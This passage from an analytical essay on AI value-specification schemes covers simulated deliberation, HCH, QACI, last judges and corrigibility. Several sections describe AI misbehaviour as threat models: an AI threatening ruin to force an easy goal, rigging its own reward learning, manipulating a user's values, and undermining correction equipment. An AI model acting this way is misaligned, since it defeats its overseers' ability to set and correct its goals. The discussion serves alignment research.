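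Later work gives reason to doubt that simulated participants answer as real ones would. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave language models the profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans and compared their answers to eight policy questions with national surveys. Within demographic groups, the gap averaged 29 percentage points. On some questions, the answers depended heavily on how much biography the model received. On one about climate technology, 12% of the simulated citizens chose the first position when the model had their full life stories, 76% when it had only their sex, age, education and region, and 100% when it knew only that they were Korean. Among real people, 51% chose it. A designer could get almost any result on that question by deciding how much to tell the model, without telling it anything false.

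The simulated citizens then debated in groups of six for three rounds, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides. But in five of the six models tested, the groups ended up with nearly the same average split even when each participant saw only its own earlier remarks, so much of the movement came from the model rather than the other side's arguments. Adding a one-line reminder of each participant's starting position sharply reduced the number who switched. Groups in which nobody switched scored at least as well as the others on nearly every measure of discussion quality, so someone reading the transcripts might not notice that the reminder had kept participants from changing sides.

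Jang and colleagues also built simulated participants from the survey records of 498 people connected with a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The simulation did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how they changed. Jang and colleagues suggest using such simulated debates to bring out arguments, not to represent a public.

Other versions change different parts of the design. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), model "lawmakers" from one party exchange and rate positions on a bill, and a mediating model writes a statement that seeks common ground while keeping as much of the diversity in those positions as it can. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) compares debates among five model participants with data from 407 members of twelve citizens' assemblies. The model participants were markedly alike, and the study also tests whether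 this came from giving them all the same instructions.

This evidence shows that a process can look like good deliberation while its settings determine much of the outcome. It doesn't measure how far a designer could steer a faithful model of Ana, who would have firmer opinions than a language model playing a part.

### Programmers who want their own way

Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers of coherent extrapolated volition could decline to start the process, or shut it down before the final decision, but must not adjust it once it was running ("Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not"). He called them "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else.

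Programmers who can shut the process down can also steer it, by restarting it with new designs until they like the answer. Yudkowsky calls this gerrymandering and would allow about three tries. Choosing among three designs gives the programmers log₂(3), or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, where one bit is the influence of a single yes-or-no choice. Sixteen tries would give them four bits.

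A designer who can preview the outcome doesn't need much control over any single setting, because they can try many designs. Suppose each design has an independent 10% chance of producing the answer the programmers privately want. The chance of seeing that answer at least once is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, with three tries and about 81% with sixteen. Three options for each of the six choices described above give 729 combinations, enough to find even an answer with a 1% chance per design almost every time. Real designs would give related results, so the true chances would be lower.

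Yudkowsky also opposed letting programmers pick the wisest people to extrapolate, and preferred to extrapolate everyone. He argued that programmers who write their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into the process are taking over the world by proxy. By this standard, choosing Ana as the only deliberator or using one modelled person, as Christiano does, is already a very large intervention.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that if the programmers don't steer the process, the extrapolated majority might vote to exclude a minority, or to let people create and torture conscious beings on their own computers. He refused to write in a bill of rights to prevent this, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He was willing to let someone check the result and veto it. Anyone who thinks some rights hold whatever a majority concludes has a reason to want a little steering, and the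 remaining dispute is over who should do it.

### Can an AI influence someone it never talks to?

The AI that will act on Ana's answer also has an interest in what she writes, because some goals are easier to score well on than others. A commenter on Christiano's post feared that the AI would get the modelled person to name an easy goal, and had in mind influence that doesn't require a message.

Suppose Ana is deciding between two goals for an AI. The careful goal is a world that is good for people and animals, on which the AI can expect to score 60 out of 100. The easy goal is that everyone fills in a form saying they are satisfied, on which it can score 100. She uses her computer to predict what the AI would do, and finds that its policy is to work hard if she chooses the easy goal and let the world fall into ruin if she chooses the careful one. She chooses the easy goal to avoid the ruin,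 so the AI scores 100 instead of 60.

Many agents would not carry out this threat, because once Ana had named the careful goal, ruining the world would only lower the AI's score. But an AI might carry it out if it chooses one policy in advance for every case and then keeps to it, as some theories of rational choice recommend. Such a policy helps the AI only if Ana predicts it and changes what she writes. If she never tries to predict it, the AI has no reason to adopt it.

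This is the reasoning behind the reply that the process should take no input from the AI and should hand over its result blindly. The commenter who gave that reply compared the arrangement to the usual problem of confining a dangerous AI, except that here the people are in the box and have to keep the AI out. A model of the AI running on Ana's computer needs the same precautions as any other dangerous program she might write.

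The drawback is that Ana has to set a goal for a machine whose behaviour she can't examine. Another participant expected the people inside to want at least a partial simulation of the AI, to see what it would do with different definitions. The first commenter agreed that they could allow this once they were powerful enough, and said the AI is supposed to affect its score by changing the world, not by influencing the people who decide how to calculate the score. Ana would still have to judge when she was ready to look at the simulation, and by then her values might have drifted for centuries.

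If the AI only predicts the process and never runs it, as Christiano intended, Ana's answer is a fixed mathematical fact. The AI can't tire or interrupt her, and it can't change the answer by thinking about it. But it still has a motive to interfere with anything the definition leaves open. If the designers switch it on before they scan Ana's brain, it can affect who is scanned and what mood that person is in at the time. And if the predicted Ana would predict the AI's behavior, its policy can still influence her.

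Prediction also has risks that involve no steering. The AI acts on its estimate of what Ana would write, so a wrong estimate has the same effect as Ana writing something else. One commenter feared that an AI unable to find a shortcut to the answer might seize enormous resources to work it out.

### When learning a goal becomes choosing one

Armstrong showed how an AI could interfere with the process of being taught its values, using an example borrowed from a comedy sketch. An AI is undecided, at 50% each, between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which value is right. It already expects the programmer to say "cake", but its values won't change until it hears the answer. If it asks, it will value only cake and will bake one, for a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, for a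 score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask, because that gives the higher score.

Armstrong's remedy, which he calls conservation of expected ethics, resembles a rule about evidence. A rational person can't expect, on average, to become more confident of something by looking into it, because if they did, they should already be more confident. Similarly, an AI can learn that cake is right, but its actions must not change the probability it expects, on average, to give that answer. Armstrong found that this isn't enough, and that the rule has to hold given any fact the AI might learn. Otherwise, an AI that expected to hear "the right choice is whichever is harder" would still avoid asking.

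Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, made this more general. The Leike here is the same researcher who later proposed the simulated public. They consider an agent that learns its goal while already acting on what it has learned. A policy π produces a history h, the record of what the agent did and saw, and the history determines how likely the agent is to end up with each reward function R, a rule for scoring outcomes. The average reward function it ends up with is

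E(π) = Σ P(h | π) × Σ P(R | h) × R,

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The learning process is riggable if E(π) depends on π, which means the agent can push what it expects to learn in one direction.

Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and settles the matter by asking one parent. The banker's reward is easier to earn, so it is worth 10 and the doctor's is worth 1. If q is the chance that the child hears "banker", the child expects

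10q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 9q.

The child gains from any way of raising q. Whether it can do so depends on what it knows about its parents.

| What the child knows | q if it asks its mother | q if it asks its father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father will say doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
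| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

In the first row, the child picks its career by picking which parent to ask, so it learns nothing, and it will give up points to do this. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking its mother, whichever career turns out to be right. It still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 points that way and only 1 by asking its father. Yet asking her is worse by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. The child would accept any penalty below 9 points. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every riggable process leads to this kind of waste under some relabelling of its reward functions, and that an unriggable one never does.

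The second row is safer, but the agent can still influence the outcome. When the parents disagree, the child's choice still decides its career, although the child can't predict which career that will be. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

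In the third row, the answer depends only on how the world already is, so the child can only discover it. A process with this property is called uninfluenceable, and any uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

Simple learning programs in a small grid world behaved as the theory predicts. When both parents would have said "doctor", the program avoided them and went straight for the banker's money. It earned 4.9 points by its own scoring but −0.1 by the correct standard. A program with a version of the same process that it could not influence went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

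An AI that briefs real deliberators and will later pursue whatever goal they choose is in the same position as the child. It can steer them without lying by choosing which accurate briefing they read first. A prediction of Ana based on a brain scan taken before the AI existed is closer to the third row, if her answer doesn't depend on predicting the AI.

### What it costs to keep the AI out

Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy with an envelope. An AI told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write it itself. It can't do this if the instruction refers to what someone wrote an hour ago. If the instruction refers instead to what someone would have written in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on, the AI can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the message would otherwise have been.

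Locking the specification in advance also locks in its mistakes. Suppose that a year after the AI starts work, the designers notice that their question to Ana used "people" in a way that leaves out children. If they can still amend the question, the AI has a reason to encourage or prevent the amendment, depending on which version is easier to satisfy. If they can't, the error stays. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so much of the specification has to be exactly right beforehand. That includes definitions of ordinary words, since an AI that learns by "asking a parent" has to be told what counts as asking and what counts as a parent.

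Basing the answer on what would have happened without the AI's interference gives control back to the designer, who has to specify that default. In the grid world, the default was that the child walks to its mother, so the correct career became whatever she said. If the default had been walking to the father, the same method would have made his answer correct. The AI can't rig the result in either case, but the designer decides which parent's answer counts by choosing the default.

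Having many designers makes it harder for one of them to choose the default that suits him, but they may still share blind spots, and each may trade support on one setting for a favour on another. Yudkowsky saw a longer-lasting problem with building compromise into the starting rules, because people who later want to remove it have to compromise on how to do so. A lottery avoids the bargaining, and Yudkowsky joked about rolling thirteen dice to set the random numbers in his own program. If designers agree on sixteen acceptable designs and draw one by lot, an answer with a 10% chance under each design is back to a 10% chance overall. But they give up the right to use the design they think best, and somebody still has to draw up the list.

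Armstrong's 2015 paper proposes keeping corrections possible by raising the AI's score to make up for what it loses by accepting them. Suppose an AI expects to score 10 with its present goal and 1 with the new one. When its goal changes, the designers add a constant 9 to its score, so it expects 10 either way and has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. But it also has no reason to protect the equipment that delivers the correction, and might dismantle it if it needed the materials. It could also build other AIs that accept no corrections. Because it gives its later goals no weight until the change, it would sacrifice any amount of what it will later value for a tiny gain under its present goal.

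## Do short episodes and resets keep values in place?

Even if a designer keeps the AI out and never changes the settings again, Ana's values could easily change over a thousand years alone. He could instead limit how long anyone inside the process thinks. Each morning, a fresh copy of Ana, exactly as she was when she entered the house, reads a message from the previous copy. She works for a day, writes a message for the next copy, and stops, so no copy is ever more than a day older than Ana was when the designers scanned her. Each such stretch of thinking is called an episode, and each return to the original Ana is a reset. A thousand years of deliberation takes about 365,000 episodes.

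Short episodes and resets deal directly with the slow fading of Ana's concern for animals. The copy who wakes on the last morning remembers treating a dog yesterday, and she cares about animals as much as the original Ana did. But she also inherits a great deal of writing from earlier copies. If a copy in year 300 wrote that the question was settled and that animals deserve almost no weight, the last copy may accept that conclusion even though her own feelings haven't changed.

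Christiano and Tamsin Leake, another alignment researcher, each worked out a design of this kind. Christiano arranges the copies in a tree, and Leake puts them in a chain.

### A tree of copies

Christiano first described HCH in January 2016 and posted it again as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would answer them if he had the same machine. When he consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. If H(q, M) is what Hugh answers to question q when he can use machine M, then

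HCH(q) = H(q, HCH).

Christiano thought this was the best precise definition available of a person's enlightened judgement, though he saw plenty of problems with it.

Suppose someone asks Ana what a powerful AI should do about farm animals. She can't work that out in a day, so she splits it into smaller questions, such as which animals feel pain, and sends each one to a copy of herself. Every copy starts from the same saved state and knows nothing of the sender's day except the question. She may split her question again, or answer it outright if it is small enough. Each answer goes back to the sender. The process freezes the sender while she waits, so waiting doesn't use up her day. She then combines the answers she receives, writes her own and stops.

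One reader asked how this ever ends, since if Hugh passes each question on unchanged, every copy will too, and nobody will do any work. Another reader replied that Hugh should answer whatever he can and otherwise ask only for parts of the problem. If the questions don't get smaller, the equation above can have several solutions, some of them alarming. The commenter cousin_it described a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy receives it, every copy returns it, and the equation holds. Christiano agreed that someone would have to rule out bad solutions and shouldn't count on the AI to find a good one.

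Fixing the number of levels removes the ambiguity. Copies at the bottom answer without help, and copies at each higher level consult the level below, so a brainwashing answer can appear only if some copy writes it. Cousin_it asked what ten levels could do if each copy had a day to think and could ask ten questions. That makes about 1.1 billion copies and three million years of work, although no copy thinks for more than a day. Christiano guessed that this might be enough to start without calculus and reach general relativity, at least if copies could send references to stored notes. He added that most people were less optimistic.

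Nobody can run a billion copies of a person, so Christiano also defined versions that an AI could approximate. In one, a program predicts what the person would say after consulting that same program. In another, a program learns to give the answers that the person would rate most highly after consulting it. Using ratings weakens the protection because the program selects every message for the impression it makes on the reader. Armstrong's marketing worlds reach the top of the list through the same kind of search.

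### The same day, again and again

Leake's QACI design begins with a real event, in which an AI sends a person a large random file, the "question". The person spends a day thinking and sends back a file, the "answer". The AI does nothing else until it receives the answer, and then it starts to pursue a goal. The question file contains nothing useful, but it marks a place in the world where a different file could have been. The AI's goal depends on what the person would have answered if that file had contained something else.

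The AI can now reason about a chain of days that never happened:

1. The file asks for a mathematical function that represents human values. By evening the person has some notes and sends them.
2. The same day begins again, but this time the file contains those notes and a request to improve them.
3. The chain continues until someone sends a file that opens with an agreed phrase, followed by a formula. The AI takes the formula as its goal.

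Between links, everything except the file resets, including the person's memory, their mood and the outside world. The file can contain software, so a later copy can inherit tools as well as notes.

Leake and Persson, at the research group Orthogonal, turned the idea into mathematics. The AI has to find the question and the answer inside a mathematical description of the whole universe. Their definition relies on simple, fast programs that can find the question file and replace it with another file of the same length. The answer must carry a signature, a string computed from the answer and the question, so that the search doesn't mistake some other file for the reply. They set its length at 2^31 bits, about 270 megabytes. The definition also favours the matching file that is closest in time, because an attacker could otherwise plant files for the AI to find. Resets don't protect against that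 attack, because the AI could take its goal from someone else even if Ana's values stayed in place.

The person inside can also abandon the resets. Leake lets each copy decide whether to call one more copy, several copies or a completely different process of reflection. On her second morning, Ana could ask for a thousand uninterrupted years in a simulated village, and all the dangers of long deliberation would return.

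### Sobel's forgetful adviser

Two decades earlier, Sobel had considered wiping his fully informed adviser's memory between lives so that living one wouldn't distort her experience of the next. In what he called the amnesia model, she lives one life, forgets it, lives another, and at the end gets all her memories back so that she can compare the lives.

Sobel worried mainly about the end of the process, when someone suddenly remembers a vast number of incompatible lives. That person may not be sane, and there is little reason to trust her ranking of those lives. She would also have to rank them from some point of view, and each life would have given her a different one.

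HCH and QACI avoid this because nobody gets the memories back, and the last copy has only reports. But Sobel considered an adviser who learns about lives from reports, and thought that a description can't always convey an experience to someone who has had nothing like it. Suppose one copy of Ana spends her day in a simulated slaughterhouse and writes that it was unbearable. The next copy may fully believe this report and still give it less weight than the first copy did.

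### How much a reset repairs

The earlier formula for Ana's long-run chance of being intact also works for a chain of messages. Let c be the chance that a copy who receives a sound message writes a corrupting one, and r the chance that a copy who receives a corrupting message writes a sound one. In the long run, the share of sound messages is again

r / (r + c).

If a single Ana drops a value, she also loses her reason to restore it. A fresh copy still has the value and reads the bad conclusion as an outsider, so a reset may do more to raise r than to lower c. If c is 0.1% and fresh copies reject nine in ten corrupting messages, the long-run share of sound messages is about 99.9%.

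For a message that persuades nearly every fresh reader, though, r is close to zero. The copies are all the same person in the same state, so a message that persuades one will probably persuade the next. If one episode in a million produces such a message, the chance of avoiding one over a thousand years of daily episodes is about 69%. At one in 100,000, the chance is under 3%. A person who remembers being fooled may grow harder to fool, but a reset erases that memory too, and later copies have no warning unless an earlier one managed to write it down.

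In a tree, the outcome depends on how easily each copy believes the others. Let e be the chance that a copy goes wrong by herself, and s the chance that one bad answer from below makes her own answer bad. If she asks ten questions and these chances are small, her total chance of giving a bad answer is roughly

x(n) = e + 10 × s × x(n−1),

where n is her level, counting up from the bottom. If s is 5%, x settles at twice e. If s is 20%, the risk from below doubles at every level, and over ten levels a failure rate of one in a million grows to about one in a thousand at the top. The dividing line is at 10%, or one divided by the number of questions. Asking more questions gives Ana more help, but it also means that she has to be more sceptical of each answer.

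### An argument by induction

In 2017 a critic of Christiano's approach complained that it needed a trustworthy agent to start from, and that human beings don't qualify. A supporter of the approach agreed about human beings. The supporter also agreed that it isn't enough to fix problems until nobody can think of another one, and sketched the sort of positive argument that might justify confidence. It concerns a simulated person called Som who works for an hour at a time:

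1. Start with the questions that reach the system from the rest of the world.
2. Give a reason to think that such a question is very unlikely to change Som's values much within an hour.
3. Add every question that Som could write while splitting up one of these, then every question Som could write while splitting up those, and so on.
4. Give a reason to think that Som never deliberately turns a harmless question into a corrupting one.
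5. Guard against accidents, for instance by running the system many times with different random noise and taking a vote.
6. Conclude that no question in the whole set is corrupting, so no copy of Som's values ever drift.

The argument has the form of a proof by induction. The base case is that an ordinary page of text almost never corrupts a person in an hour. The supporter defended the next step by pointing out that a corrupting page would take a lot of work to write, and that Som wouldn't want to write one unless already corrupted. The argument seemed clearly right for Go problems or mathematical conjectures, since no Go problem changes anyone's values. The supporter called the sketch sloppy and said they would want a much better version before anyone ran such a system.

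One gap is that the argument covers the questions passed down the tree, but Som also reads the answers that come back up, which are often longer and more persuasive. Another is that "very unlikely" may not be unlikely enough. The risks add up across a tree of 1.1 billion copies, so the designers would need a risk of about one in 100 billion per copy to be sure of keeping the total below 1%. Ana has lived only about 16,000 days, so her record can't support a figure that low. The designers would need an argument for why the failure can't happen, and nobody has one for moral questions that is as clear as the argument for Go.

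### Where the induction could break

Wei Dai asked what made the outside pages safe. The supporter conceded that a powerful reasoner elsewhere could write a page that would corrupt Som, but assumed that none existed. Dai replied that even someone with a model of Som and fairly crude optimisation methods could probably do it, and that the system would therefore be safe only if its builders were far ahead of everyone else.

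The persuasion experiments are slightly reassuring. Selecting the most persuasive drafts added little to a chatbot's effect, and most of the effect of a single conversation wore off. But those chatbots had one chance with each person. An attacker who can run a copy of Ana can try one page after another on her, starting from the same state each time so that she never becomes suspicious. As with her search through possible futures, enough tries will turn up even a very rare failure.

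In Ana's case, the designers can keep strangers from running her and stock the library with books written before anyone could have modelled her. This makes the base case fairly believable for a sealed process that runs only once, much more than for an assistant that answers questions from a world full of other AIs. The remaining danger comes from inside the process. Suppose a copy of Ana wants to state an argument as clearly as possible. If she has her computer generate a million drafts, test them on other copies and keep the one they find most convincing, she has unintentionally carried out Dai's attack on herself.

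Dai's next objection does not depend on search. Short-lived copies have to pass information to one another to do the work of someone who thinks for days or years. One copy may have a false and corrupting philosophical epiphany and pass it on. Ana, for example, could sincerely write a corrupting page, convinced that she had made the most important discovery in the history of the project, and she would put her best work into explaining it. The supporter's case for the inductive step does not cover this, because it was only that nobody would go to the trouble of writing such a page on purpose.

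Of Dai's three objections, this one weakens the argument most, because the copies' honesty doesn't protect against it. Something loosely similar happens among language models. Twenty AI researchers tested autonomous agents in a live laboratory setting for two weeks and recorded, among other failures, unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another. Those agents had lasting memories, unlike Ana's copies, and they weren't deliberating about values.

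The supporter proposed to deal with accidents by comparing many runs, which would probably remove an epiphany that came from pure chance. Dai pointed out that this wouldn't help if Som tended towards certain wrong lines of argument, either by nature or because of the strange environment, since most runs would then go wrong in the same way. Nearly all the free conversations between Claude instances went down the same path, so a vote among them would have endorsed it. Resets can make a shared tendency worse. If Ana had slept badly before the scan, or had just quarrelled with a farmer, all 365,000 of her mornings would begin in that mood.

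Dai's last objection was that the system's answers affect the questions people send it later, so later questions no longer belong to the harmless set the argument started with. Someone could submit a series of innocent-looking questions, use the answers to build a corrupting page, and then submit that page. The supporter thought this was the biggest problem for the structure of the argument. The objection is serious for a system that people consult every day. It is much weaker against a process that answers one question and then ends, although messages inside that process still have to pass from copy to copy.

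Dai doubted that anyone could argue rigorously for the safety of such a system without a theory of what makes philosophical reasoning reliable. Dai compared the problem to cryptography, where researchers broke all of the earliest deployed public-key systems and took decades to find a good enough definition of "secure". Dai expected the concepts in AI alignment to be harder to define and the experiments harder to run. The supporter had no good answer to the objections and promised to think about them.

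### Would smaller messages be safer?

If bad ideas spread through messages, a designer can try making the messages smaller. Christiano separates two problems in *Universality and security amplification*. In the first, he imagines that one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A group of his copies could reduce this to one day in a billion, because two of them are very unlikely to have the urge at once. He calls this reliability amplification. The second problem is that if a clever argument can convince one copy to sabotage the project, showing it to ten copies would convince all ten.

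Suppose a copy fails once in a million episodes, and the page it is reading causes a tenth of those failures, while the rest are chance. Voting among a large enough group of copies can remove almost all of the chance failures. But the group will still fail about once in ten million episodes, however many copies vote, because they all read the same page.

Security amplification is meant to deal with failures caused by bad inputs. Christiano measures security by how hard a bad input is to find, which matters more than how common bad inputs are when someone is looking for them. He hoped for a method that multiplies this difficulty each time designers apply it. If each round made the search ten times harder, six rounds would make it a million times harder.

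His candidate was meta-execution, in which no copy sees a large question whole. Ana might be asked only whether claim A is consistent with claim B. A and B are references to stored text, and she can ask further small questions about them. A manipulative essay could be in the system without any copy reading the whole essay.

If messages were very short, designers could test every possible one in advance. A message of 20 bits can take about a million forms, and showing each of them to a fresh Ana for an hour would take 120 years of simulated time, which is normal for this kind of proposal. At 40 bits, it would take 125 million years. Ten words drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand come to about 100 bits, so complete testing becomes impractical well before messages are as long as an ordinary sentence. The testers would also need a way to tell whether a message had corrupted Ana or taught her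 something.

Critics saw a different weakness in meta-execution. The copies can jointly carry out any computation, so the group could run a manipulative program that none of its members understands, just as a hundred clerks could each copy one word of a letter without anyone reading it. One reader described the approach as building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and saw no reason to expect the bureaucracy to behave well.

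Small messages can also stop Ana from using the judgement that was supposed to protect her. Dai gave the example of a translator, whose skill is largely a feel for the language that she couldn't write down as rules. If she sees only a few words at a time instead of whole passages, she can't use most of that skill. Ana's sense that an argument is manipulative may also depend on seeing the whole argument, including its tone and what it leaves out. Forum discussion of the idea later nearly stopped. A reader who searched LessWrong for security amplification and meta-execution found one passing reference in three years.

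### What short-lived workers have managed

The research nonprofit Ought tested the more basic question of whether people can solve hard problems in small pieces. In its relay experiments, a programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then handed it to the next person, who had only the code and notes left behind. In another experiment, which Ought described in January 2020, people judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Participants caught some of the bad arguments by spotting an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether individual steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

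Film reviews are an easy subject compared with the moral status of crabs. If strangers can't agree on whether one sentence supports another, a chain of several hundred such judgements won't be very reliable. Ana's copies would agree with one another far more often than strangers do, but partly because they make the same mistakes.

Language models have since done much better on a task that suits the method. In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had them solve a 20-disc version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. This takes more than a million moves in the right order. For each move, the researchers made several fresh calls to a model, giving each call little more than the current position and instructions for the general strategy, and chose the move by a vote among the answers. They threw out replies that were badly formatted or unusually long,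 since these were more likely to be wrong. The models completed the puzzle without an error.

So a very long chain of very short episodes can stay on course, but several features of the puzzle made this possible. A few lines describe everything the next worker needs to know, every move is either right or wrong, and the researchers supplied the strategy. The models' remaining errors were also independent enough for voting to remove them. A copy of Ana deciding how much weight to give crabs has none of these advantages, and working out the strategy is part of her task.

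### What nobody can learn in a day

Cousin_it doubted Christiano's guess about general relativity, because a day isn't long enough to become fluent even in calculus. A copy near the top of the tree would have to combine answers about curved space without knowing enough mathematics to understand them. She could follow written rules for combining the answers, but then the rules would have to contain the understanding, and they would have to be written by another copy who was also less than a day old.

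Yudkowsky's broader complaint in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* was that Christiano's reply to each difficulty partly answered it but seemed to make another one worse. Yudkowsky couldn't find one concrete setup in which the whole scheme worked. Short episodes illustrate the problem. A designer can shorten the day and shrink the messages to limit corruption, but then the copies may be unable to do the work. Long files, shared notes and longer days would help with the work, but they would also give corruption more ways to spread. Christiano acknowledged that the more guarded the person is, the less the system can do, but the more likely it is to reflect that person's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could manage both.

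Long arguments are a problem even when no single part is difficult. If Ana can read 300 pages in a day, no copy can finish a 3,000-page case. Ten copies can read 300 pages each and report that their parts are sound, but none of them will notice that page 40 and page 2,900 use "suffering" in different senses. Leake has suggested files of a gigabyte, which would hold about half a million pages of plain text. Ana would need more than four years to read one, so she would have to rely on summaries and software from earlier copies that she had no time to check. Even much smaller files can take a whole day to read. Once catching up on the project takes that long, no copy can add anything until someone shortens the notes, and whoever shortens them decides what every later copy will know.

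Some of what people learn never gets into notes. After twenty years in practice, Ana can tell from the way a dog stands that it is in pain. Her copies keep that skill because she had it when the designers scanned her, but none of them can acquire another like it. The same may be true of moral change. A copy could learn in one day that crabs feel pain, and every later copy could check the evidence and accept it. But Ana came to care about dogs partly by living and working with them, and a copy who has read a page about crabs has not lived or worked with any.

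A designer could compromise on year-long episodes, so that a thousand years of deliberation would take a thousand copies. Each copy would have time to learn calculus or get to know some crabs, but would then have to explain what she had learned in a message to a successor who had done neither. A year in a house without animals is also long enough for her concern for them to start fading before she writes the message.

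## Can deliberators be supervised, compared or screened?

A copy of Ana who has spent a year in a house without animals may not notice that she now cares less about them, but someone who stayed outside might notice at once. A designer could therefore seek an outsider's approval of her answer, compare it with the answers from other runs, or examine her mind while she is deciding.

### What can a last judge see?

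The last judge can approve or veto the predicted outcome, and Yudkowsky suggested choosing someone tolerant and broad-minded for the role. Even such a judge has to decide whether something shocking is a mistake or moral progress, and Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future at all.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI gives each individual whatever that individual's own extrapolated mind would want. Nothing in the mind of a six-month-old aims at becoming an adult human, so the AI might turn babies into powerful minds that never become human in any ordinary sense. The last judge would see the grieving parents and read the philosophers' wise-sounding justifications. Yudkowsky thought this outcome would be like following philosophy off a cliff, but he could imagine a much later civilisation that saw nothing wrong with it.

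If the judge is a fresh copy of Ana, she can read the conclusion alone or the argument for it as well. Suppose 80% of runs end in a sound conclusion and 20% in a corrupted one. A judge who sees only the conclusion will veto most things that startle her, perhaps 90% of the corrupted conclusions and 70% of the sound ones. This reduces the corrupted share from 20% of all conclusions to about 8% of those she accepts, but she blocks 74% of all runs.

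If the judge is another Ana who reads the whole argument, she might accept 95% of the sound conclusions. But an argument that has already corrupted one Ana will probably convince another. If she also accepts 90% of the corrupted conclusions, her veto only reduces their share from about 20% to 19%. A stranger would be less vulnerable to arguments that exploit Ana's particular weaknesses, but might veto a sound conclusion just because he has different values.

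The designers also have to decide what to do after a veto. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a sensible team whose judge keeps stopping the launch while a rival prepares something much worse. The team may conclude that the judge is faulty and go ahead without it. The strict judge above would veto three runs in a row about 41% of the time, so a team could easily face repeated vetoes. Reckless people who are sure their goal is right might remove the judge sooner.

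The essay also considers a judge extrapolated from a person called Steve. The designers misunderstand what a human mind is, so their procedure produces a being based on Steve's neurons that differs from him in an important way. The being understands the mistake, but because it isn't human, it feels uneasy about overruling a project that humans began, and it lets the launch proceed.

The story is far-fetched, but any judge that designers base on the same assumptions as the AI's goal can fail along with it. Requiring the judge to approve of the procedure that produced it makes this worse, because that excludes judges who understand what is wrong with the procedure. The essay doesn't reject the idea of a last judge, but compares it to a seatbelt, which is dangerous only if the driver thinks it prevents all injuries.

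### Which Ana should an AI supervisor obey?

An AI could supervise Ana for the thousand years, helping her think and warning her when something seems wrong. It would then have to identify whose wishes to follow. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, explores this problem through the example of a valet and an ageing billionaire. A corrigible assistant is, roughly, one that is helpful and keeps the user in control.

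The billionaire wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which photographs to put on top. A fair valet would bring a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on. But suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows that the billionaire also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. Armstrong asks whether the valet should coax him.

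The billionaire may also be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but be badly wrong about what he was like then. The valet then has to choose whether to serve the man as he is, as he was, or as he thinks he was. Armstrong concludes that an assistant with this much influence can't stay corrigible without working out what the user's values really are, and that once it has, corrigibility adds little.

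In the comments, Christiano suggested asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it says that it wants to make him value X, he will tell it to stop, and it will. A dishonest AI would need more and more lies to answer his follow-up questions, so it would have to fail flagrantly. An AI that starts out roughly corrigible should therefore let its user correct it to be more corrigible, which Christiano calls a basin of attraction. Armstrong replied that truthful answers can mislead too. A manipulative valet could say that he was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities.

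Wei Dai worried about an AI that has no intention of manipulating anyone and openly offers to explain the best arguments for and against valuing X. But it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and by trying to explain them clearly, it also makes them very convincing. The user ends up with the wrong values despite asking questions and getting honest answers.

Dai asked whether such an AI should answer to the original user or the current one. If it answers to the original user, nothing pulls it back to that person's views once it has changed the user's mind, but if it answers to the current user, the basin of attraction moves whenever the AI changes what the user wants. Christiano chose the current user, and wanted the AI to influence people's values only in ways they want, so that they would be no worse off than if they reflected without it. Dai feared that even small errors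 about what people want could compound.

Ana's case shows how this could happen. If the AI slightly misjudges how she wants to change, she might end each year giving animals 1% less weight than the year before. She would hardly notice the change, and at the end of every year she could honestly say she was happy with the AI's help. After 300 years, she would give animals about 5% of the weight she gave them at first.

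The original Ana would notice this immediately, but if she had a veto, she might also reject what her later self had learned about crabs. The rule suggested by Shemmer's work would do better here. It requires the later Ana to be able to explain her conclusions to the original one. The later Ana can point to evidence about crabs, but she can't give any reason why she stopped caring about dogs. The rule wouldn't stop a trap, because a trap comes with an argument.

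Christiano didn't expect any AI to remove the risk of moral error. He thought a good one would be cautious about irreversible decisions, and he suspected that changes such as compulsory schooling and weaker family ties had already done more than AI would to change people's values in ways they wouldn't have endorsed. Dai answered that he was only asking for an AI as competent in moral philosophy as in science and persuasion. They agreed that corrigibility alone doesn't provide this, but Christiano gave the problem a lower priority.

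### Comparing separate runs

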